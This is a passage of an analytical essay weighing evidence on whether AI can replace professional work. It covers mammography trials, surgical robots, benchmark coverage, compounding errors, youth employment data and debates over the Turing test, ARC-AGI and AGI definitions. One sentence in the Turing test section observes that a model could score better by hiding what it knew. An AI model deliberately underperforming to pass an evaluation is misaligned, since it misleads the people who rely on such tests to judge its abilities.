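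The best evidence on working practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, this design could not have reduced reading work by more than half.

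Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be chance, so headlines about a 12% reduction overstate the result. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

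Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding them early may still save lives, but the trial didn't measure deaths.

General-purpose models have done much worse than radiologists on difficult images. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), by Suvrankar Datta and colleagues, used 50 hard cases, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had given them. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. A few weeks later, the group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to score higher than the trainees. These models are about a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The hard cases also don't represent a normal day's work, in which many scans show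 nothing wrong.

| Radiologist's task | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Read screening mammograms | MASAI, with a radiologist still reading each one |
| Look for one specific problem on one type of scan | Studies of individual approved systems |
| Diagnose a difficult case from images | *Radiology's Last Exam* |
| Choose the right scan for a patient | Not in these tests |
| Take tissue samples, guided by images | Not in these tests |
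| Discuss results with patients and other doctors | Not in these tests |

Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. If that still holds, a machine that read every image perfectly would cover about a third of their hours.

Meanwhile, radiologists have become more numerous and better paid. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Demand for scans has grown too, so AI may still save work. But hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be short of them.

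### A gallbladder operation without a surgeon's hands

Robots take part in almost a quarter of American operations, but a surgeon controls every movement (Science Friday, *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself*, 2025). Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University built SRT-H, a system that controls the robot's movements itself. In July 2025, the team reported that SRT-H had performed part of a gallbladder removal on each of eight sets of gallbladders and livers from dead pigs.

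This part of the operation has 17 steps. According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, the robot identifies the right duct and artery, grips the tissue, places clips and cuts with scissors. It learned from 17 hours of video with captions describing each step. This stage requires precision because clipping or cutting the wrong duct can cause lasting harm. A complete operation also includes entering the abdomen, freeing the gallbladder from the liver, removing it and closing the wound.

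The robot succeeded all eight times, though Electronics360 notes that it was slower than a human surgeon. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* says the robot still had "routine help from humans", so an assistant would have to stay in the room.

Eight successes in eight attempts could still mean a true success rate as low as 69%. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in perhaps 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show with reasonable confidence that a robot does no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury.

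Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. An earlier robot from Krieger's group, STAR, stitched intestines back together in four living pigs in 2022, but it needed markers on the tissue and followed a more rigid plan. No trial of SRT-H on a living animal or person seems to have been published. A fair test would start with complete operations on living pigs and count every time a surgeon had to step in.

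### What a licence and an insurer require

A medical board licenses a person who has a degree, has passed the exams and has worked under supervision. It can also investigate complaints and take the licence away. Regulators instead authorise AI as a device for a particular use. A high score on HealthBench therefore doesn't entitle a model to practise medicine, just as an exam result alone doesn't entitle a student to practise.

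In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program allowed to diagnose alone. It checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and no specialist has to read them. Its trial included 900 patients at ten ordinary clinics. The investigators agreed beforehand that it must detect at least 85% of the patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%. The authorisation covers only this diagnosis, in one group of patients. The company accepts legal responsibility for the program's mistakes and carries malpractice insurance.

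Without such an arrangement, a doctor who relies on the AI can usually still be sued, and so has a strong reason to spend time checking its work, which reduces the savings. From December 2026, a new European directive will treat software as a product, so injured patients can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. That may move some of the risk from doctors to AI companies, which would then need to know how often their systems cause harm and how severe that harm is.

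Updates also make testing harder, because a company can replace a model much faster than a surgeon's skills change, and evidence from the old model may not apply to the new one. The FDA can approve planned changes in advance if the company specifies how it will test each new version.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that gives AI more autonomy than most. An AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval, and insurance covers its mistakes. Before the system can do this for a class of medicine, doctors have to review 250 renewals in that class. Even if all 250 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

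## From test scores to jobs actually replaced

GPT-5.5 does at least as well as professionals in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval, but no occupation has lost close to 85% of its workers. This is partly because tests cover only some of the work. AI also makes errors that add up over a long assignment, and people still have to check its results and do whatever it can't. Even an AI that could do a whole job would replace workers only if employers decided to use it that way.

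### What the benchmarks leave out

Wang and colleagues, who found many programming problems but few from management or law in 43 benchmarks, also sorted the problems by the skills they require. Two skills dominate, "getting information" and "working with computers". When occupations are weighted by how important each skill is to them, these account for only about 3.1% and 2.4% of American employment. Dealing with other people hardly appears in the benchmarks, though nearly every job requires some of it. A nursing assistant, for example, may have to persuade a frightened patient to stand up.

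Together, the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skills and 56.5% of the areas of work, which would correspond to 35 of 41 skills and 13 of 23 occupation families. These figures overstate the coverage, because a single problem is enough to count a whole skill as covered. Many of the problems are also simpler than ordinary work, since 27% require only one skill.

Wang and colleagues' count is only a rough measure of what developers work on, because a problem in a famous benchmark counts the same as one in a benchmark that hardly anybody uses. A language model sorted the problems and agreed with human checkers about 90% of the time, so a figure as small as 0.3% for legal work is not exact. But the imbalance is far too large to come from sorting errors.

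A test score measures performance only on the part of a job that the test covers. If a test covers half of an occupation's hours and a machine can do 90% of that half, the test shows that the machine can do 45% of the work. The machine might do the other half equally well or not at all.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, the machine gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of finishing the job without an error is then p to the power n.

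| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A machine whose success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 99% would finish more than twice as many 20-step jobs. This is one way a machine could go from useless to useful quite suddenly while its scores on short tasks rose by a few points.

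The formula stops working once the machine can check its work and try again. Let c be the share of errors that a check catches and r the chance that a second attempt fixes a caught error. The success rate per step then becomes

p + (1 − p)cr.

If a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step job 36% of the time. Adding a check that catches 80% of errors, and a second attempt as good as the first, raises success to 98.8% per step and 79% for the whole job. But a machine that misread the instructions will probably misread them again. If the second attempt fixes only one caught error in five, the job succeeds just 42% of the time. Some errors, such as an email to the wrong client, can't be undone even if a later check catches them.

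The errors may not be independent either. Suppose the machine makes no mistakes on half of its jobs and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average per step is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of 20-step jobs, compared with 36% if its errors were independent.

The evidence on long jobs is mixed. Wang and colleagues split recordings of agents at work into steps and found that success in programming fell sharply as the number of steps rose. On the Remote Labor Index, though, projects that take people longer weren't harder for AI agents. The two results may be compatible for two reasons. Hours of human work are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, and in the latest round of the Remote Labor Index, another AI agent sent faulty work back for revision.

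Wang and colleagues suggest splitting a job into pieces short enough for the agent to meet a chosen success rate. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, an employer who wants an 80% success rate on each piece can hand over at most four steps at a time. A 20-step job then becomes five pieces, and about one of them will fail. Someone must be paid to divide up the work, find the failed piece and put the results together.

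### The hours that people still work

If a machine takes over a share a of the hours in a job, and checking its work takes a share c of the original hours, each worker's output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − a + c).

If the machine itself takes no time, automating 80% of the hours raises output per worker at most fivefold when no checking is needed. If checking takes a tenth of the original time, the limit falls to about 3.3-fold, because the worker spends 30 hours on what used to take 100. Checking matters more as the machine improves. Even if the machine did all the original work, a worker who had to spend a tenth of the original time on checks could produce at most ten times as much.

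The number of jobs that disappear depends on how much more people buy. An employer with 100 workers would need only 30 to produce the same amount. If the service became cheaper and customers bought twice as much, the employer would need 60, and if they bought 3.3 times as much, it would need all 100. Growing demand for scans is one reason hospitals now employ more radiologists than before the software arrived.

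The formula also assumes that an employer can combine the leftover hours and give them to fewer people. This is often easier in an office than in physical work. If machines took over 80% of the work of ten nursing assistants, the remaining hours would add up to two full-time jobs. But two people couldn't do that work if it consisted of helping patients out of bed, and patients in ten wards all wanted to get up at eight in the morning.

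### Gains and adoption at work

In studies cited by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI raised marketing output by 50%, software developers' productivity by 26% and customer support workers' productivity by 14% or 15%. The gains are smaller in work that requires deeper reasoning. In all these cases AI helped people produce more, which is far from replacing them.

A gain in one part of the work also leads to a smaller gain for the customer. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work behind a new version of a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If developers write code 26% faster, a version that took 100 hours now takes about 92, so the company can release roughly 9% more software. If the extra code has more faults, or nobody wants the extra features, the gain is smaller still. A study that counts lines of code or completed programming tasks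 would miss all of this. The company's profits may rise even less, because it has to pay for the AI and competitors with the same tools may force it to cut prices.

Many organisations use AI, but few use it extensively. In 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of the business. However, Stanford HAI reports that in nearly every business function, the share using AI agents was below 10%. An organisation that bought one chatbot subscription and one that automated its whole accounts department would both count towards the 88%. A third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. In nearly every function, the expected cuts were larger than the cuts already made.

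Figures for the whole American economy show little sign of replacement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 series that should change if AI began to substitute for labour on a large scale. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of substitution, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Productivity growth beyond what added labour and capital explain has stayed close to recent levels. One of the two series with strong evidence is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. But that share has been rising for a long time, so its continued rise is weak evidence about AI.

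### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched employment figures come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in theory affect.

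Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers' headline figure of 19% is the gap between these two changes. If employment in the two most exposed groups had grown as fast as in the other three, it would have gone from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% lower than 110. Older workers show no comparable gap.

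The whole 19% shortfall comes to roughly 0.9% of the jobs that existed in November 2022, because workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. It does not mean that young people lost 19% of their jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations, not because they dismissed them more often. The share of young workers who left their jobs fell at least as much in those occupations as in the least exposed ones. A test based only on layoffs would have missed this change. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

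The ranking measures exposure to language models, so the figures can't show whether robots are replacing workers. A warehouse worker who lost a job to a robot would probably count as a loss in the less exposed group and make the gap look smaller. Employment rose among young home health aides, who are also in the less exposed group.

### Did AI cause the gap?

Attributing the measured gap to AI is an interpretation. The researchers' own summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), calls the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and several of those differences could also have reduced hiring.

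Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, adjusting for one explanation at a time. They used firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Employment change at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
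| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0, not statistically significant |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and may have made firms more cautious about hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and the Stanford researchers credit them with suggesting a check for the effect of interest rates. Accounting for rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. But the check's measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the rise affected office work.

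Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The broken ladder*, point out that jobs exposed to AI are often jobs people can do from home, where beginners are harder to train. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four countries. AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 when analysed separately. When both are included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

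When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall. The two teams use data from different sources and define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler go by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson's team goes by age, so a 40-year-old who changes careers is a junior hire only under Lambert and Schindler's definition. Neither result settles the matter until someone applies both definitions to the same workers.

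Adjusting for education halves the gap, for which there are two possible explanations. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, which would mean that adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers, so education can't explain the whole gap.

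During the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to other occupations. They have since lost about 30, but the first 13 only reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain.

The ADP firms may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points at these firms but only 2.2 in a large national survey, where the true figure could have been zero. The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at around 21 to 23 points. It differs most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the gap in white-collar industries is probably real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country.

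The best evidence for AI's role is that young workers' employment fell most where automation was common, but didn't fall in the same way where people mainly used AI as an assistant. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The researchers identified the type of use from records of what people ask Claude to do, separating requests that hand over a task from those that ask for help with it. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, though those states may well have more remote work too.

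Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is more direct, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises two such studies with opposite results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employer encouraged the use of AI. Firms that adopt AI may also have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet say how much of the decline it explains.

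### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect replacement to be slow even if machines become very capable. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun even in software development.

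His main example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. An earlier essay in AI as Normal Technology lists similar obstacles for AI, including training, reorganisation and new laws. It adds that people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do. On this view, no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make the past a poor guide.

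Ajeya Cotra expects much shorter delays where companies are keen to automate. For example, she allows AI companies and chipmakers a couple of years to automate their work once machines can do it. Electricity may be a poor comparison for such companies, because an AI that could do any engineer's job could also help redesign the engineering department, whereas a motor can't rearrange a factory. These companies also understand the technology and don't have to persuade an outside buyer, such as a hospital board, to adopt it.

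The two sides could both be right about different industries. Chip design might change within two years while nursing takes thirty. The two sides disagree about what happens in the companies most eager to adopt AI, and about whether fast automation there would speed up change in the rest of the economy.

Most of the current figures fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect today's stable total employment, ordinary productivity growth and rarity of AI agents. Cotra would also expect little replacement so far, because her timeline starts only when machines can do the work, and a model that completes 16% of freelance projects can't yet do most of it.

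According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is evidence against the idea that every stage of adoption is slow, but not against Narayanan's claim about the last stage, because people can use a chatbot without reorganising a company.

The gap in the hiring figures for young workers remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, so it isn't limited to the companies keenest on AI. If AI caused most of the gap, many firms changed whom they hired in under four years without first rebuilding their organisations, which would count against the slow view. If remote work caused most of it, we can learn very little from the figures about how fast firms replace people with AI.

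Both predictions are hard to refute. Narayanan can count any rapid change as early use rather than reorganisation, and Cotra can say that any company that hasn't automated didn't yet have the means. To compare them, someone would have to choose a company and a test of capability in advance, then count the human hours that go into each product. Suppose machines pass the agreed test for a chip maker's engineering work in 2028. If the company still needs 90% as many human engineering hours per chip design in 2031 as it did before, Cotra's estimate of a couple of years was too short. If it needs only 10% as many, the change Narayanan expected to take decades took three years, at least in that company.

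## How criteria are raised after machines meet them

A test can settle an argument only if people accept the result. Several times, a machine has met a criterion that people had taken seriously for decades, and many of those people then adopted a harder one. Some had learned from the result that the old test was bad, while others seem to have disliked the result.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an "odd paradox" in her book *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with the problems nobody could solve yet.

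The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar point around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation is about what people call a technology, while Tesler's own version is about how people see themselves. People stopped calling speech recognition AI when it became an ordinary feature of phones, and they didn't have to change any of their beliefs to do so. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

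The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) gives a more recent example. The entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin told the writer that the new language models impressed him but clearly weren't intelligent. The remark alone doesn't show whether he had good reasons for thinking so.

People raise the criteria in tests of practical work as well as in tests of intelligence, even though an employer who wants parcels sorted doesn't care whether sorting them takes intelligence. Benjie Holson, for example, raised the criteria in his second set of robot chores. It is therefore useful to know when a harder test is justified.

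### Three reasons and three questions

People who replace a test after a machine has passed it usually have one of these reasons:

- The test was a poor stand-in for the ability. The machine really did pass, but it lacks the ability that people assumed a pass would require.
- The test was faulty or had leaked. Perhaps the answer key contained mistakes, or the machine had seen the questions in training.
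- The result was unwelcome.

Outsiders can't observe motives, and one person may have several. It is easier to examine the argument for the new criterion by asking three questions:

- Did anyone declare beforehand that a pass would be enough?
- Would the critics have accepted their own objection before the machine passed?
- Does the new requirement apply equally to humans?

Asking for more after a machine passes a test is a change of position only if someone had said that passing would be enough. An objection published years before the result can't be a reaction to it. A requirement that most people would fail is too strict for a test of human-level ability. These points don't prove whether an objection is right, since someone who hates a result can still find a real fault in the test.

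### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which critics called brute force, and it could only play chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that chess had stood for thinking in general but suddenly became less important in debates about intelligence after the match.

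Hofstadter had changed his mind 15 months earlier, after Deep Blue won one game of a match it went on to lose. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Scientific American also credits him with the argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humanity distinct, and his own remark could be an example of this.

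But he had a good reason to drop chess as a test. He had in effect declared a win sufficient because he believed that only a general intelligence could manage it, and Deep Blue showed that this was false by winning without any. The objection that Deep Blue could do nothing else was also part of his view from the start, since he had predicted that a pure chess program wouldn't be good enough. The requirement to do other things applies equally to humans, and every human chess champion meets it, because they can all hold a conversation and make a sandwich.

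### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He thought a machine might think and still fail the test, but he accepted a good performance as enough.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the Turing test several times. In their early versions, each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

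Their 2025 experiment followed Turing's original design, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers randomly assigned 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform to be judges or human conversation partners. Each judge typed to both partners on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which one was human.

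Some models received only a short explanation of the game. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

| Model | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

Because the judge has to pick one of the two, GPT-4.5's 73% means judges picked the real person 27% of the time. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Even when GPT-4.5 had no persona, judges mistook it for the human more than 30% of the time, the error rate Turing had predicted.

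The news that large language models had passed the Turing test drew little attention. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* wrote that AI shouldn't count as having passed until it does so under further conditions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness and that raw brainpower is no longer the real issue.

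The details of the experiment support him. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to believe that a partner was human if it made typing errors or didn't know something. A model could therefore do better by hiding what it knew, which would make an accountant worse at the job. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, passed as human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%, so the test isn't a good measure of general ability.

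Many objections to the Turing test were also made long before GPT-4.5's result. Nilsson wanted to replace it with his employment test in 2005, and Cohen listed other people's complaints in the same year. Someone who considered the test decisive until 2025 and worthless afterwards has more to explain than the earlier critics, because Turing had said in advance what passing would mean.

A stricter version of the test could still be fair. Expert judges might spot GPT-4.5 more often, but they would also have to recognise real people more reliably than these judges did. Raising the pass mark above 73% in the existing version would make no sense, because a machine would have to be judged human far more often than the people it competes against.

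### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so every puzzle uses a different rule.

| Version | Released | What it tests | Early score | Later score |
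|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Finding a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) and 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% or 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| 2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, and combining and applying rules | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | Near human level after about a year |
| 3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning in games without instructions | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

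It took five years for a model to do well on version 1 and about a year for models to approach human level on version 2. Astra's result on version 3 came after just over five months.

The double scores reflect different conditions. o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Astra's scores on version 3 differed because of the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second scaffold arguably allows a fairer comparison with humans, because people who play these games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Someone who wanted to play down the 99.9% could still call that scaffold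 special help. The standard scaffold is better for comparing different companies' models.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the scores. o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles, but ARC Prize, which now runs the series, reports the best results only on puzzles it keeps wholly or partly private. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it can't rule out that a company has trained on very similar puzzles.

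How much passing a test proves depends on what its designers claimed a pass would show. Chollet wrote in 2019 that if a system solved the ARC-AGI puzzles at human level, people could program it with a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally need humanlike intelligence. He also admitted that he hadn't established the test's validity. When OpenAI's o3 did well, he called its ability to adapt to new tasks unprecedented in the company's GPT models and said that all intuitions about AI needed updating, but added that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving AGI.

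His 2019 claim was probably too strong. Ten months after o3's result, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. o3 had also not quite reached the human level he had in mind. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when harder tests are legitimate, says o3 surpassed the human baseline, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

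At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in version 2, and ARC Prize says that people can solve every game in version 3. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It presents each version as a measure of the remaining gap, so passing a version closes one known gap. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize hasn't claimed that it is AGI.

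However, a series of tests that looks for remaining gaps can only find places where humans are ahead. Its designers choose puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard, so the machines' near-zero scores at each launch are weak evidence of how they compare with people overall. Someone who chose tasks that machines find easy and people find hard could make people score just as badly.

In 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the series an end point in principle, but the condition is very strict, because one unusual kind of puzzle could keep it unmet long after machines could do every paid job.

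### The case that machines have already passed

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They start from how people judge each other. People infer that a colleague understands something from what the colleague says and does, without looking inside the colleague's head, and no single test decides the matter.

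Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the four researchers' university, describes three levels of evidence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires work such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. The researchers say models have reached the first two levels and that hardly any humans reach the third.

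They then answer objections by comparing machines with humans. If inventing facts disqualified a machine, false memories would disqualify people. If intelligence required movement, Stephen Hawking's illness would have made him less intelligent. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they answer the complaint that models wait for instructions by noting that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. They also argue that critics who demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries want something no ordinary person could provide.

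The article's argument is a strong reply to anyone who keeps finding new reasons to discount a machine's achievements, but readers of Daily Nous found two weak points. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then dismisses the requirement that it do tasks involving movement as human bias. If controlling one's body is a cognitive task, the machine has to do it under the article's own definition.

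The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether the same behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in a machine and in a person. In principle, an enormous table of prepared replies could supply one side of any typed conversation without being intelligent. He compared the problem to buying fruit. A glance normally shows that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't if many people had spent years making convincing imitations.

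Maudlin's point helps clarify how to treat humans and machines equally. A test should require the same ability of both, but it may reasonably require more evidence from a machine. A hospital can assume that a human applicant will recognise a frightened patient, but it has to check whether a robot will, for the same reason Davis gave for distrusting human exams.

Even if the four researchers are right, machines might be far from replacing most workers. The researchers treat movement, initiative, speed and profitability as separate from intelligence, but a nursing assistant needs at least the first three. For example, an assistant needs initiative to notice, without being asked, that a patient has stopped eating.

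### The case that the standard was clear and is unmet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks people have mostly lowered the standard. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he repeats his May 2023 definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, approved this definition. Marcus objects to companies' newer definitions based on work or profit, since a collection of special-purpose systems could meet the work-based ones.

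Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the Nature article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They trace their standard to a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a broad range of environments. If that was the standard all along, people who reject benchmark scores as proof of AGI haven't changed it.

They also argue that a machine can reach the same answer as a person through a very different process. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This difference could matter a lot in a job such as fraud investigation, and a test that counts only correct verdicts would not detect it.

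Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 on the share of tasks that AI can do, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Studies from 2023 can't show what 2026 models can do, and a small productivity gain could also result from slow adoption.

The claim that the standard was clear is only partly convincing. Marcus has kept the same definition, which he published well before the Nature article. But it doesn't specify a sample of tasks, a judge or a threshold, so two people could both accept "flexible and general" and never agree on whether Astra meets it. The concrete tests he and Ernest Davis proposed are much better in this respect. One requires a machine to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which an observer could check over a weekend.

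Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems are weak at pursuing goals independently and handling novelty. The games in version 3 of ARC-AGI test both, and Astra's result is direct evidence against a general inability to do either. They could reply that simple games with fixed rules are still a benchmark and that, by their argument, which predates Astra, no benchmark would be enough. That reply would be consistent, but they would then have to say what evidence could change their minds.

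Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the Nature article's underlying theory, functionalism, which defines a mind by what it does and not by what it is made of. Employers can mostly ignore that dispute because they pay for what a machine does.

### False summits

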